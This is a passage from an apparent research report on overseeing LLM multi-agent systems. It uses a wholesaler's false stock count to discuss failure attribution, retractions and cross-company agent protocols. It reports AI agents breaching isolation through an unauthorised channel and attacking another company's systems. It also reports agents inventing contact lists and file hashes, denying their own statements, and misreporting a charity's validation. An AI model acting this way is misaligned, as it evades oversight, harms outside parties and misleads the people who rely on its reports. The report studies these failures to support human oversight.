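| M2 keeps "unconfirmed" and the limit | 0 | 15 |
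| M2 also forbids any offer before a recount | 0 | 1 |

Restoring the warning prevents the promise of 1,000 units, which supports the suspicion about M2. But in most runs the sales agent still promises goods that don't exist, because the limit of 500 was too high. So whether repairing M2 fixes the failure depends on what the overseer counts as a failure. Du and Chen address this in their auditing system, Audita, by having the operator define the bad outcome as a precise condition that is either true or false.

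The result also depends on how exactly the system can repeat a run. In Du and Chen's method, a replay is exact only if the model's weights are fixed, the environment starts from the same random seed and the replays run one at a time. A server that processes several requests together may round its calculations differently, which can change the output. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't control all this, so it has to run each version many times and compare the results statistically. With 20 runs of each version, the difference between 18 and 15 in the last column could easily be due to chance.

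*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that altering one step when replaying a failure often changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination too, so different replays may point to different culprits. The overseer should make the smallest change that tests the suspicion and check whether the later messages still resemble the originals.

If the cause isn't obvious, the overseer can repeat the whole task unchanged several times and compare the runs. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) use such comparisons to estimate how likely each action is to have caused the failure. This probably wouldn't help much with the stock count, because if M1 contained the same false number every time, nearly every run would fail and there would be few successful runs to compare with the failures.

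### Why "which step caused it?" has two defensible answers

Most of the research on failure attribution assumes that one step is to blame, but researchers define that step differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, agent i's mistake at step t is decisive when

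Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the answer is the earliest one. If the failure is the promise of 1,000 units and the warehouse report is treated as a step, the answer is M1, because a true count in M1 would have prevented the promise.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking the agents' duties into account. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. They blame the second agent, because the run could have recovered until then. M1's false number was also recoverable, because M1 required a recount before any large offer. The stock agent's job was to pass that requirement on, so the answer is M2.

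Both answers are reasonable. M1 points to a fault in the warehouse's counting, and M2 points to one in the handoff. The wholesaler should fix both, and if a report named only one "root cause", the other fault would remain.

The second answer also depends on who had a duty to check. On a strict reading, failure wasn't inevitable after M2, because the planning or sales agent could still have asked for a recount. If a human reviewer had approved M4 with M1 on the screen, the reviewer would probably be to blame under Chen and colleagues' rule. Such a rule is much easier to apply fairly if the company wrote down everyone's duties before the failure.

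In practice, experts also disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts their starting with code, so the two find fault with different steps.

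Disagreement isn't always this high. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.91 for one set of tasks and 0.67 for a longer, code-heavy set. Agreement may be higher here partly because the annotators chose one critical step instead of marking every step that contributed. The type of task probably matters too.

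### How well automatic attribution works

Tracing a failure to its source by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems for a benchmark called Who&When, published in May 2025. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total finding the responsible agent and step in each failure, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

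The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain it. The table averages the published results for two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
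| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two figures people often quote together as the benchmark's result, 53.5% and 14.2%, came from different methods. The best method for finding the step was less than three percentage points better than guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the correct steps.

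The methods were more useful for analyzing many failures together than for analyzing any one of them. In one widely used system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though it couldn't trust the methods' results for a particular failure.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, gives the judge (the model used to find the cause of a failure) much more information. Its records of 220 failures include each agent's inputs and set-up as well as its outputs, and the systems can be run again from a chosen step. In the tests below, the judge also had the correct answer to the task.

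| What the judge could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's summary describes an improvement of up to 76%, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30% in how often the correct step was found. Most of the gain came from keeping the inputs, and replay added only three percentage points. Without access to the correct answer, the version with replay found the correct step in 27.6% of cases.

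Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In one of the three systems, the judge identified 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. M2 is this kind of mistake, because its effects appear only when an agent makes a promise and the goods run short.

Xia and colleagues report higher figures for AgentLocate. One model proposes a cause for the failure, three others review the proposal, and the researchers use the reviews to train the first model further. On the part of Who&When with automatically generated systems, AgentLocate found the right agent in 69.05% of cases and the right step in 38.10%. These percentages are consistent with 29 correct agents and 16 correct steps in a test set of 42 failures. The runs in this part have at most ten steps, and the training used other failures from the same benchmark, so a company shouldn't expect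 the same results on its own logs.

They also found that when methods blamed the wrong agent, it was most often one that checks or retrieves information late in a run, when earlier mistakes first become visible. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) similarly reports that many of the reviewed predictions named a later step in the same chain of errors. In the wholesaler's case, an automatic judge might therefore blame the sales agent for M4.

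The longer runs in Who&When remain harder. The method in *Diagnosing with Insights* found the exact step in 25.86% of those cases when it had the correct answer. The more recent *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still found that every method it compared was much worse at identifying the step responsible for a failure than at identifying the agent responsible.

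In and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that models look bad at attribution largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. In their test, a model reads each log several times, and the researchers rank the steps by how often it marks them. They then compare this ranking with the experts' using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the steps marked by the most experts are near the top.

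| | Longer runs | Shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Best combination of three models | 0.50 | 0.82 |

These results show that models do much better than chance when reasonable alternatives count as correct. But I don't think they settle the argument, because the score for longer runs is still modest, and a step that only one expert marked may be that expert's mistake. The practical advice is useful either way, since combining models from different companies worked better than asking one model repeatedly, and a ranked list gives the overseer several places to look.

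Most of these figures come from models that were no longer the newest by late 2026, so current models may do better. The best step-level result above is still wrong more than 60% of the time. For now, the overseer should use an automatic judge to suggest which steps to read and replay first.

### Why the scores can't be compared

The 14.2%, 33.3% and 38.10% figures come from different tests, so they don't necessarily show steady progress. Tests differ in whether the judge is given only outputs or the full trace, and in whether it is given the correct answer. Conditions can differ even when the benchmark is the same. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) takes failures from TraceElephant but discards the agents' inputs, which are the benchmark's main advantage.

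Studies also differ on what counts as a correct answer. If an agent invents a fact and a checker misses it, a judge that names the checker would be right under Chen and colleagues' rule but wrong under Zhang and colleagues'. Some researchers also accept an answer within a set number of steps of the labelled one. On the longer runs in Who&When, a judge that read the whole log at once found the exact step in about 4% of cases but came within five steps in 43%.

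Benchmarks also obtain their failures in different ways. Who&When contains failures that happened on their own. Its much larger successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the creators of Who&When Pro inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This makes it clear which error caused the failure, but the inserted error may stand out. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can help a judge locate the error without understanding the failure. In another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier tied with GPT-4.1 because it did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so a different mix would have put one of them ahead.

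A company that wants to know how well a method would work on its own agents has to test it on some of its own failures whose causes people have already established.

### When several steps share the cause

Sometimes an investigation can't find a decisive step because there isn't one. Reid and colleagues call this "diffuse causation", where harm results from many individually reasonable actions. They distinguish it from cases where the records are incomplete or the decisive step is just hard to identify. Better records help investigators find the decisive step in those two cases, but not when causation is diffuse.

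In the earlier case, three customers are each promised 400 units. If a recount has confirmed 500, each promise is reasonable by itself, but withdrawing any one still leaves 800 units promised, so no single correction prevents the failure. *DCFA* (2026) would attribute the failure to the step whose correction reduces it most, but here all three promises tie, and the useful finding is that no rule limited the total promised.

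Du and Chen give each agent a degree of responsibility instead of naming one culprit. Audita first excludes messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding certain other messages fixed at what actually happened. The degree is

ρ = 1 / (messages removed + messages held fixed)

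Removing any two of the three promises would be enough, so each promise gets a degree of ½. The degrees are not shares, so they don't have to add up to 1. A missing action, such as a warning an agent should have sent, can also get a degree.

In the original example, removing any one of M1, M2, M3 or M4 would have prevented the false promise, so all four get a degree of 1. That is correct but not much help, so Audita also checks whether each agent broke a duty that the company had set in advance.

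| Message | Degree of responsibility for the false promise | Did the sender break a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | No, if the warehouse may send unconfirmed counts with a warning |
| M2 | 1 | Yes, it left out the status and the limit |
| M3 | 1 | No, the limit never reached the planning agent |
| M4 | 1 | Only if the sales agent had to reserve stock first |
| M5 | 0 | No, it came after the promise |

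This separates the two earlier answers, since M1 and M2 were both causes but only M2 was a breach. However, the finding of fault depends on the chosen duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but not the facts, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases.

Audita was tested on teams of agents that solved school mathematics problems. Each method's score measured how far its division of responsibility among the agents was from the correct one, so 0 is perfect. An ordinary model judge scored 0.589, and the version of Audita that doesn't need the correct answers scored 0.159. In 95% to 98% of the teams' failures, responsibility was shared between the agent that made the mistake and an agent that should have stopped it from affecting the result.

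In a second test with simulated factory accidents, Audita made no errors. But the test favored Audita, because the researchers built the accidents around the causal structures it can represent, and the simulation was fully repeatable. The ordinary judges' results are more informative. When an accident was nobody's fault, they blamed someone every time, even though the instructions offered "none" as an answer, so the wholesaler couldn't use them to find out whether anyone was at fault.

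### Why the agents' own explanations are weak evidence

If investigators ask the stock agent why it left out the warning, its answer may be unreliable. The agent's context may no longer contain M1, and even if it does, the agent will write a new explanation that may have little to do with how it produced M2.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared how agents assigned responsibility with how they behaved. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose how far to go into an area where the rewards were larger but a predator was more likely to catch them. The average of the two choices determined the outcome for both. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The researchers compared 800 agents, all based on Llama-3.3-70B, with 764 people who had played the same game.

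The agents' accounts carried some information, since agents that had taken more risk than their partners accepted more responsibility, much as people did. Agents and people both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, although the agents did so less.

But these accounts revealed little about how an agent treated its partner. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests also showed less self-serving bias when they assigned responsibility. Among the agents this link was weaker, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An overseer who read the agents' fair-minded accounts might therefore wrongly expect them to cooperate well. Okada and colleagues caution against relying on such accounts for oversight.

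The study covers one model in one game, and it gave the agents fixed attitudes to risk, so it can't show how often a stock agent would misreport its reasons. But it is a good reason to check any explanation against the record. If the stock agent claims that M1 arrived without a warning, the overseer can use the log to confirm or refute this. If it claims it considered the warning unimportant, the overseer can replay M2 with a more prominent warning and see whether the result changes.

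### A case with more than 70,000 messages

Real investigations can be far larger than the wholesaler's. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and around 700 of them had joined the attack.

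At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 583 hours to read 70,000 items, or more than 14 working weeks. Investigators of a case this size have to choose what to read, and a random sample answers only some of their questions. Suppose 1% of the items, or 700, discuss a particular plan. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, because

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

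But if the plan began in seven messages, the same sample would miss all seven about 97% of the time. Random sampling can show what was common among the agents, but to find where a plan started, investigators have to follow the links back from the attack, as the overseer did from M4 to M1.

Motives are harder to establish than the order of events. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This caution is appropriate because agents' messages to one another about their aims are also self-reports. They are better evidence than explanations given afterwards, since the agents wrote them while acting and other agents may have acted on them, but investigators still have to compare them with what the agents did.

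## Correcting a false statement that other agents have used

If the overseer tells the stock agent that there are only 140 units, that agent may stop repeating 1,400, but the message doesn't change the other agents' contexts. The overseer needs a retraction, which withdraws a statement and the conclusions that depend on it.

Suppose the warehouse finishes its recount on Wednesday, after the sales agent has sent M4 and two days before the delivery is due. By then, the false count could have left traces in all of these places.

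| Place | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Planning agent's context | "1,400 available" |
| Planning agent's summary of earlier work | "Well stocked, offer 1,000" |
| Shared planning file | 400 units left to sell next week |
| Sales agent's long-term memory | "This product is never short" |
| Haulier's schedule | Two trucks for Friday |
| Customer's agent | A promise of 1,000 units by Friday |

Only the first entry contains the number 1,400, and the last two are outside the wholesaler's own systems.

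### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village's invented contact list, mentioned in the first section, shows how long such copies can last. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the Village. In spring 2025 its agents chose to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Each agent had its own computer and memory, and they shared a group chat that human visitors could join.

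According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 had the job of finding a venue and had already invented a budget and a phone. It then invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" after the story.

During the four-day search that followed, and despite repeated human corrections, Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version also included three venue contacts, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. According to the AI Village team's review of 2025, the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. That was about all the time they had in those four days, since they ran for two hours a day.

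The false belief may have lasted longer than the search. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, describes the phantom list under day 63. It also quotes a message from day 73 in which one of the organisers tells the agents that no sign-up responses have been lost. He suspects that one agent hallucinated the lost responses and the others recorded the claim in memory. This may have been a separate false belief. A language model also wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. According to the same summary, o3 gave hashes for files that weren't there, which would have made the list look even more real.

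The accounts explain the persistence differently. Reid and colleagues emphasise the empty file, which the agents treated as proof. AI Digest emphasises that the other agents accepted o3's claims without checking them and wrote them into their memories, and the review of 2025 blames sycophantic agreement. All three could be true, but each suggests a different fix. Correcting only the file or only the memories might not have been enough, because an agent that still remembered the list could have created the file again after it was deleted, and an agent that found the file could have restarted the search.

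Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it, which would have shown that Sonnet had created the empty file rather than found it. They also point out that the agents came from several companies, so a mix of models didn't prevent the problem. AI Digest eventually removed o3 from the Village after months of false claims. That stopped o3 from adding new ones but didn't remove any that other agents had already copied.

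The Village team calls its observations existence proofs because the project isn't a controlled experiment. It also reports that models from late 2025 did much better, and that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. Better models should therefore need fewer corrections of this kind, but they would help the wholesaler less, because its false count came from the warehouse and looked like an ordinary number.

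### When agents receive a correction but keep the old belief

Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, she describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated and then took a human's correction as gaslighting. The agents pointed to their logs, but these showed only that they had searched for it. She doesn't identify the document, which may have been the contact list.

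Agents can also accept a correction and then record it wrongly. In a game with secret saboteurs, the Village agents voted out Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". An overseer who counted the acknowledgements would have thought the matter was settled.

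The way agents store memories makes this more likely. Village agents update their memory every 40 actions and condense it when it gets too long. Kozobarich observes that this process tends to keep conclusions and drop doubts, much as happened in the shortened handoffs described earlier.

Adding the true fact may not be enough to correct a false statement either. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how agents offered charities a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International sent separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet told the other agents that it had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Opus then had both the rejection and the supposed validation in its memory, which was part of every prompt it received, but its emails to other organisations still came to describe the tool as "Heifer International validated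 and deploying globally".

If the harness adds the corrected figure, "140 units", to a memory that still contains "1,400 units", the agent may use either. The harness should replace the old entry, or at least mark it as withdrawn where it appears.

A correction can also be false. In the saboteur game, Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but Sonnet's confident denial still made the group doubt its own records. The agent that had first noticed the announcement apologised for "amplifying unverified information". A retraction therefore needs a source, as the original claim did. If the planning agent receives "actually 140" with no source, it should stop making offers and ask for the recount record before it overwrites anything.

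### Recording the reasons for each conclusion

Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief. A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons is satisfied and "out" otherwise. A reason can require some beliefs to be in and others to be out. When a belief changes, the program uses the stored reasons to find and update the beliefs that depend on it.

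| Belief | Reason | After the recount |
|---|---|---|
| There are 1,400 units | M1 lists them and no recount contradicts it | Out |
| The wholesaler can deliver 1,000 units | There are 1,400 units | Out |
| 400 units will be left over | There are 1,400 units and the wholesaler will deliver 1,000 of them | Out |
| The wholesaler owes 1,000 units by Friday | The sales agent sent M4 and the customer has not released the wholesaler | In |

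The recount doesn't change the last row. The wholesaler promised the goods, so it owes them whether or not they were on the shelf. The overseer learns from the correction that the wholesaler will probably break M4, but M4 stays active in the ledger.

Storing the reasons for each belief also prevents the system from withdrawing too much. If a supplier had already agreed to send 1,000 units by Thursday, the second belief would have another reason to support it, and the system would keep it.

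Doyle also required a belief's support to rest on something outside the belief. The agents in the Village could believe in the list because of the file, and in the file's importance because they remembered the list. In a truth maintenance system, that circular reasoning would not count as support.

Johan de Kleer's version, published in 1986, labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would be enough to support it. Let m stand for "the count in M1 is correct" and s for "the supplier delivers 1,000 units". The label for "the wholesaler can deliver 1,000 units" is then

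{ {m}, {s} }

The recount refutes m, so the system removes every set that contains it and leaves { {s} }. If the wholesaler has no such supplier, it can't rely on that set either. The labels let the overseer look up which conclusions depended on M1 without following a chain of links. They also let an agent prepare plans for 1,400 and 140 units side by side while it waits for a recount. But the number of sets can grow very quickly when conclusions depend on many assumptions.

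Both methods assume a program that stores beliefs as separate items. A language model's conclusions are spread through prose, and the source fields in its messages may leave out something it relied on. Marking a belief as "out" in a database also doesn't remove the sentence stating it from an agent's context. The harness has to rebuild the context with the correction and discard any cached results that came from the old text.

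### Pairing each action with a remedy

Truth maintenance can withdraw the conclusion that the wholesaler needs two trucks, but it can't cancel the booking. The classical method for undoing actions is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987 for long-running database jobs. Databases usually hide unfinished work from other users and undo all of it if something goes wrong. That becomes impractical when a job runs for hours, because anyone else who needs the same data has to wait.

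A saga instead divides the job into short steps, T₁ to Tₙ, whose results become visible immediately. Each step has a compensating step, C. If the job fails after step j, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating step makes up for an action without necessarily restoring the earlier state. Cancelling a booking frees the truck, but the wholesaler may still have to pay a fee.

| Action | Compensating step | What may remain |
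|---|---|---|
| M2: report 1,400 units | Withdraw the count | Copies in summaries, files and memories |
| M3: instruct the sales agent to offer 1,000 | Withdraw the instruction | The promise, because the sales agent has already sent it |
| M4: promise 1,000 units | Agree a change with the customer | The customer's costs and loss of trust |
| M5: book two trucks | Change or cancel the booking | A cancellation fee |

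A saga doesn't notify others who have already used a step's results. This is a serious gap for agents, because the planning agent will have acted on M2 long before anyone withdraws it. The wholesaler therefore needs both recorded reasons, to help the overseer find who used the false count, and compensating steps, to deal with what they did.

The reverse order also needs some judgement. Following it strictly would cancel the trucks before anyone spoke to the customer, who might still want the 140 units on Friday. The wholesaler might also buy the other 860 from a competitor and need both trucks. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed for forward recovery, where the system finishes the job from a saved point instead of undoing it. Buying the missing units would be roughly equivalent.

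It helps to write down the compensating step before an agent acts. If nobody can name one, that is a good reason to require a person's approval.

### Correcting 1,400 to 140

When the recount arrives, the overseer first pauses new offers of this product and any further spending on its delivery, since both depend on the false statement. Agents working on other products can carry on. A wider pause would be simpler, but it would stop sound work, as the false alarms in Elina's tests did. The pause has to reach agents in the middle of an affected task as well as those about to start one. Reid and colleagues likewise say that withdrawing a permission must interrupt running agents, and they warn that copies started by an agent can keep running after someone stops the agent.

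The harness then sends a retraction to everyone who received M2: "M2 is withdrawn. The warehouse counted 140 units on Wednesday at 10:40. This replaces the count in M1. Stop using any plan based on the old count." The harness withdraws M3 in a separate message so that the sales agent doesn't make the same offer to another customer.

**The overseer finds everything derived from the false statement.** They follow the source and parent fields forwards from M1, whereas an investigation after a failure follows them backwards. This leads to M2, M3, M4 and M5, and to the shared planning file if the harness recorded which agents wrote to it and what they had read. Because agents may omit a source, the overseer should also list every agent whose context contained M1 or M2, and every agent that read the file. Some of these agents will never have used the count, but checking them takes less effort than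 finding a missed copy later.

The figure of 400 leftover units can be recalculated. With 140 in stock and 1,000 promised, the wholesaler is 860 short and has nothing left to offer anyone else. The sales agent's note that the product "is never short" is harder to correct because it wasn't calculated from a formula. The harness should mark the note as doubtful and link to the retraction, or remove the note if nothing else supports it.

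If two trucks were right for 1,000 units, one is probably enough for 140. The transport agent should find out the haulier's deadline for free changes but leave the booking unchanged until the customer has answered. If the deadline comes first, a person has to decide whether an unused truck would cost more than being one truck short.

**Tell the customer.** The wholesaler should do this as soon as it has reserved the 140 units, because the customer may have made promises of its own. The message could read:

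"We promised you 1,000 units by Friday. A recount shows that we have only 140 in stock. We have reserved those for you and can deliver them on Friday. We are still responsible for the full order. Would you like the 140 units, and should we look for the other 860 elsewhere or cancel them?"

This message doesn't give a new date for the missing units, because no supplier has confirmed one and a guess could become a second false promise. It also leaves out wording such as "your order has been adjusted to 140", which would imply that the correction released the wholesaler from its promise, when only the customer's side can do that.

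The ledger should change only when the customer replies.

| Customer's reply | Status of M4 | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 140 and cancels the rest | Released for 860 units; 140 still due on Friday | Keep one |
| Wants the full order by Friday | Active for 1,000 units | Keep both while the wholesaler looks for stock |
| Cancels everything | Released | Cancel both |
| Doesn't reply | Active for 1,000 units; violated if they don't arrive by Friday | Keep at least one |

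An agent that replies "understood" may still have the old count in its memory, so the overseer should check that each agent acts on the correction by asking it a question whose answer depends on the new count, such as "How many units can you offer a new customer today?" The right answer is none, because the wholesaler already owes all 140 to the first customer. An agent that answers "140" has the new count but hasn't connected it with M4.

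The overseer should also inspect the stored records. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without reliably checking that the information was gone. The wholesaler's stock agent could similarly stop mentioning 1,400 while the figure remained in the planning file.

### What late corrections cost and when agents relapse

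A correction becomes more expensive as more agents build on the error. Elina's corrected results give a rough idea of the computing cost. When her program stopped a workflow because of a verified defect, the later agents didn't run. Across the comparisons without false alarms, spending on model calls fell by 17% to 53% in four workflows and hardly changed in the other two. These figures exclude the wholesaler's largest cost, which arises when M4 leaves the company.

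Agents may also ignore a correction that comes late. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents ignored a later correction in 16.5% of cases after they had agreed too early. That is 1.62 times the rate at the same stage of comparable debates, which was therefore about 10%. In other cases, agents ignored a correction first and then agreed too early. This doesn't prove that early agreement causes agents to ignore corrections, because a hard question could produce both. Still, it makes sense to send a correction before the group has settled on an answer.

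Groups of agents sometimes have a correct answer or a useful correction and then abandon it after further discussion. Pitre and colleagues count this as a recovery failure. Adding agents, assigning explicit roles, imposing a hierarchy or changing the model made no detectable difference to how often groups ignored corrections, but access to a search tool reduced premature agreement and persistent misunderstandings of the question. For the wholesaler, this suggests attaching the recount record to the retraction, so that each agent can check the evidence instead of asking other agents.

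They also trained a program to warn of such failures one round ahead. It used 304 debates and looked only at changes in the agents' answers and confidence, without reading the messages. The program caught nearly all the failures it was looking for, but that result alone doesn't show how many false warnings a reviewer would have to handle. A simple version for the wholesaler would raise an alarm if any agent's planned offers went above 140 units again after the correction. The overseer should run that check after the next compaction and at the start of the next session, when an old summary or memory could bring the false count back.

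Elina cites Itkin's *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* as showing that the timing of verification can affect whether beliefs remain stable. To show one way delay could do harm, suppose a file lists 400 units, the true count is 300, and two checking programs each report "100 too many". The planning agent applies the first report and gets 300. The second report arrives late, still based on the old file, and the agent subtracts another 100. It now has 200, which is wrong but plausible. The retraction of M2 avoids this by giving the new count and the time of the recount, so applying it twice does no harm.

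PropGuard, which Elina also mentions, uses the way errors spread to find and repair them, which suits the wholesaler's problem. Reid and colleagues point out that conformity tests measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer, or how long they resist adopting it, but not how hard it is to remove afterwards. The wholesaler would therefore learn little from a low score about whether its agents would stop using the 1,400.

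### What clearing memory destroys

Erasing an agent's memory to remove a false belief it keeps returning to also erases its other notes. In the Village, a reset would have removed the contact list from the agents' memories, along with weeks of notes on the story, the venues and the people they had written to. The empty file would still have been there for the reset agents to find.

The wholesaler would have the same problem. Clearing the sales agent's memory would delete "this product is never short", but it could also delete M4, the customer's delivery instructions and the retraction. The agent might then read M1 in an old report and offer 1,000 units again. The customer would still have the promise, but perhaps nobody on the wholesaler's side would remember making it.

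Shortening the history carries a similar risk. Reid and colleagues suggest truncating or summarising it to keep groups of agents from drifting into false agreement. That can help while a false belief is forming, but a summary made after a correction may omit the retraction and keep the error.

They also recommend saving checkpoints, so that a company can return its agents to the last state known to be good. For the wholesaler, that would be the moment before M1 arrived. A rollback undoes the agents' conclusions but not events outside the system, so before the agents resume work, the harness has to add what has really happened since then, including the recount, M4 and every other open promise from the ledger, the truck booking, and any messages from customers. The harness should include M2 and M3 only as withdrawn messages.

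Removing individual entries destroys less than a rollback, but it requires good records of which entries depended on M1. Without them, the wholesaler may have to choose between losing some sound work and leaving a false belief in the system. In that case a rollback is probably safer for agents that make promises, provided the ledger is stored outside their memories. Before using either method, the overseer should copy the old memories for the investigation.

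## Overseeing exchanges with another organisation's agents

The overseer can search the planning agent's memory to check that the old count is gone. The customer's agent also received M4, but its memory belongs to another company, so the wholesaler can see that agent's work only through the messages the two companies exchange, which are M4 and any replies.

From those messages, the overseer can't tell whether the customer's agent kept the full text of M4 or a summary, or whether that agent has made its own promises based on M4. The two companies may also want different things. Reid and colleagues attribute new failures to misaligned incentives when several organisations share an environment. No agent at the wholesaler gains anything from the false count, but if the product has become more expensive since the offer, the customer may prefer to hold the wholesaler to M4.

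### Two meanings of "by Friday"

Suppose M4 reads "1,000 units by Friday". The wholesaler's dispatch system counts an order as on time if the truck leaves the warehouse by Friday, but the customer counts it as on time if the goods are at its depot by then. The truck leaves on Friday afternoon and arrives on Monday, so the wholesaler's system records the promise as kept and the customer's records it as broken. Both logs contain the same words and the hashes match, so comparing them would not reveal the discrepancy.

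The wholesaler's ledger relies on the customer confirming receipt, so it would reveal the disagreement only after the deadline. Writing "delivered by Friday" might not help either. Under FCA, one of the International Chamber of Commerce's standard trade terms (Incoterms), the seller delivers by handing the goods to the buyer's carrier, whereas under DAP, the seller delivers when the goods reach the agreed place, ready for unloading. Stating the event, the place and the time is safer, as in "1,000 units ready for unloading at your depot by 17:00 local time on Friday".

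Luo and Leon-Garcia cite an argument that agents need more technical support for agreeing on meaning than ordinary data-delivery protocols offer. The two protocols described next provide little of this support.

### How agents exchange work under A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents built by different companies. Google released it in April 2025. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation that August, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The protocol treats agents as opaque, so they can work together without access to each other's memory, tools or plans. Adopting it would therefore not let the wholesaler's overseer see inside the customer's agent.

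The agent that starts an exchange is the client, and the one that answers is the server. Here the client is the sales agent, which approaches the customer's agent with an offer. It first reads the other agent's card, a file that lists the agent's name, skills, web addresses and login requirements. The card may have a digital signature, which shows that nobody has changed it since the holder of the key signed it. Ghumare notes that the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. An impostor can also copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. The card has no standard field for how much the agent may promise on its company's behalf.

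The sales agent then sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The customer's agent can reply with another message or open a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and state. It returns the results of a task, such as a purchase order, as artifacts.

| Task state | Meaning | Example at the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the request | It has received the offer |
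| Working | The agent is processing it | It compares the offer with the customer's needs |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | It asks about packaging |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | It waits for the purchasing manager |
| Completed | The agent has finished successfully | It returns a purchase order |
| Rejected | The agent has declined the work | The customer doesn't need the goods |
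| Failed | The task has ended with an error | The ordering system is down |
| Cancelled | The task has ended before completion | The sales agent withdrew its request in time |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | The overseer has to ask |

An overseer cannot tell from a task's "completed" status whether the wholesaler has kept its promise. The customer's agent may return a purchase order seconds after M4, which completes the task while the wholesaler still owes the goods. After that, nobody can cancel the task or add a message to it. When the recount arrives on Wednesday, the sales agent has to start a new task that refers to the old one, because A2A has no operation for withdrawing an earlier message.

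Authentication happens outside the messages. In production, agents must encrypt their traffic, and the server must authenticate every request using credentials that the client obtained separately. Each message labels its sender only as "user" (the client) or "agent" (the server). The wholesaler therefore has to save the authenticated identity with each message, or it may be unable to show later which company sent it.

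### What the wholesaler could prove about M4

| What the overseer wants to prove | Evidence the wholesaler could have | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The sales agent sent M4 | The saved text and message identifier | The customer's copy might differ |
| M4 reached the customer's agent | A reply over an authenticated connection | Whether the agent took the deadline into account |
| The customer accepted | A purchase order returned as an artifact | Whether the agent had authority to accept |
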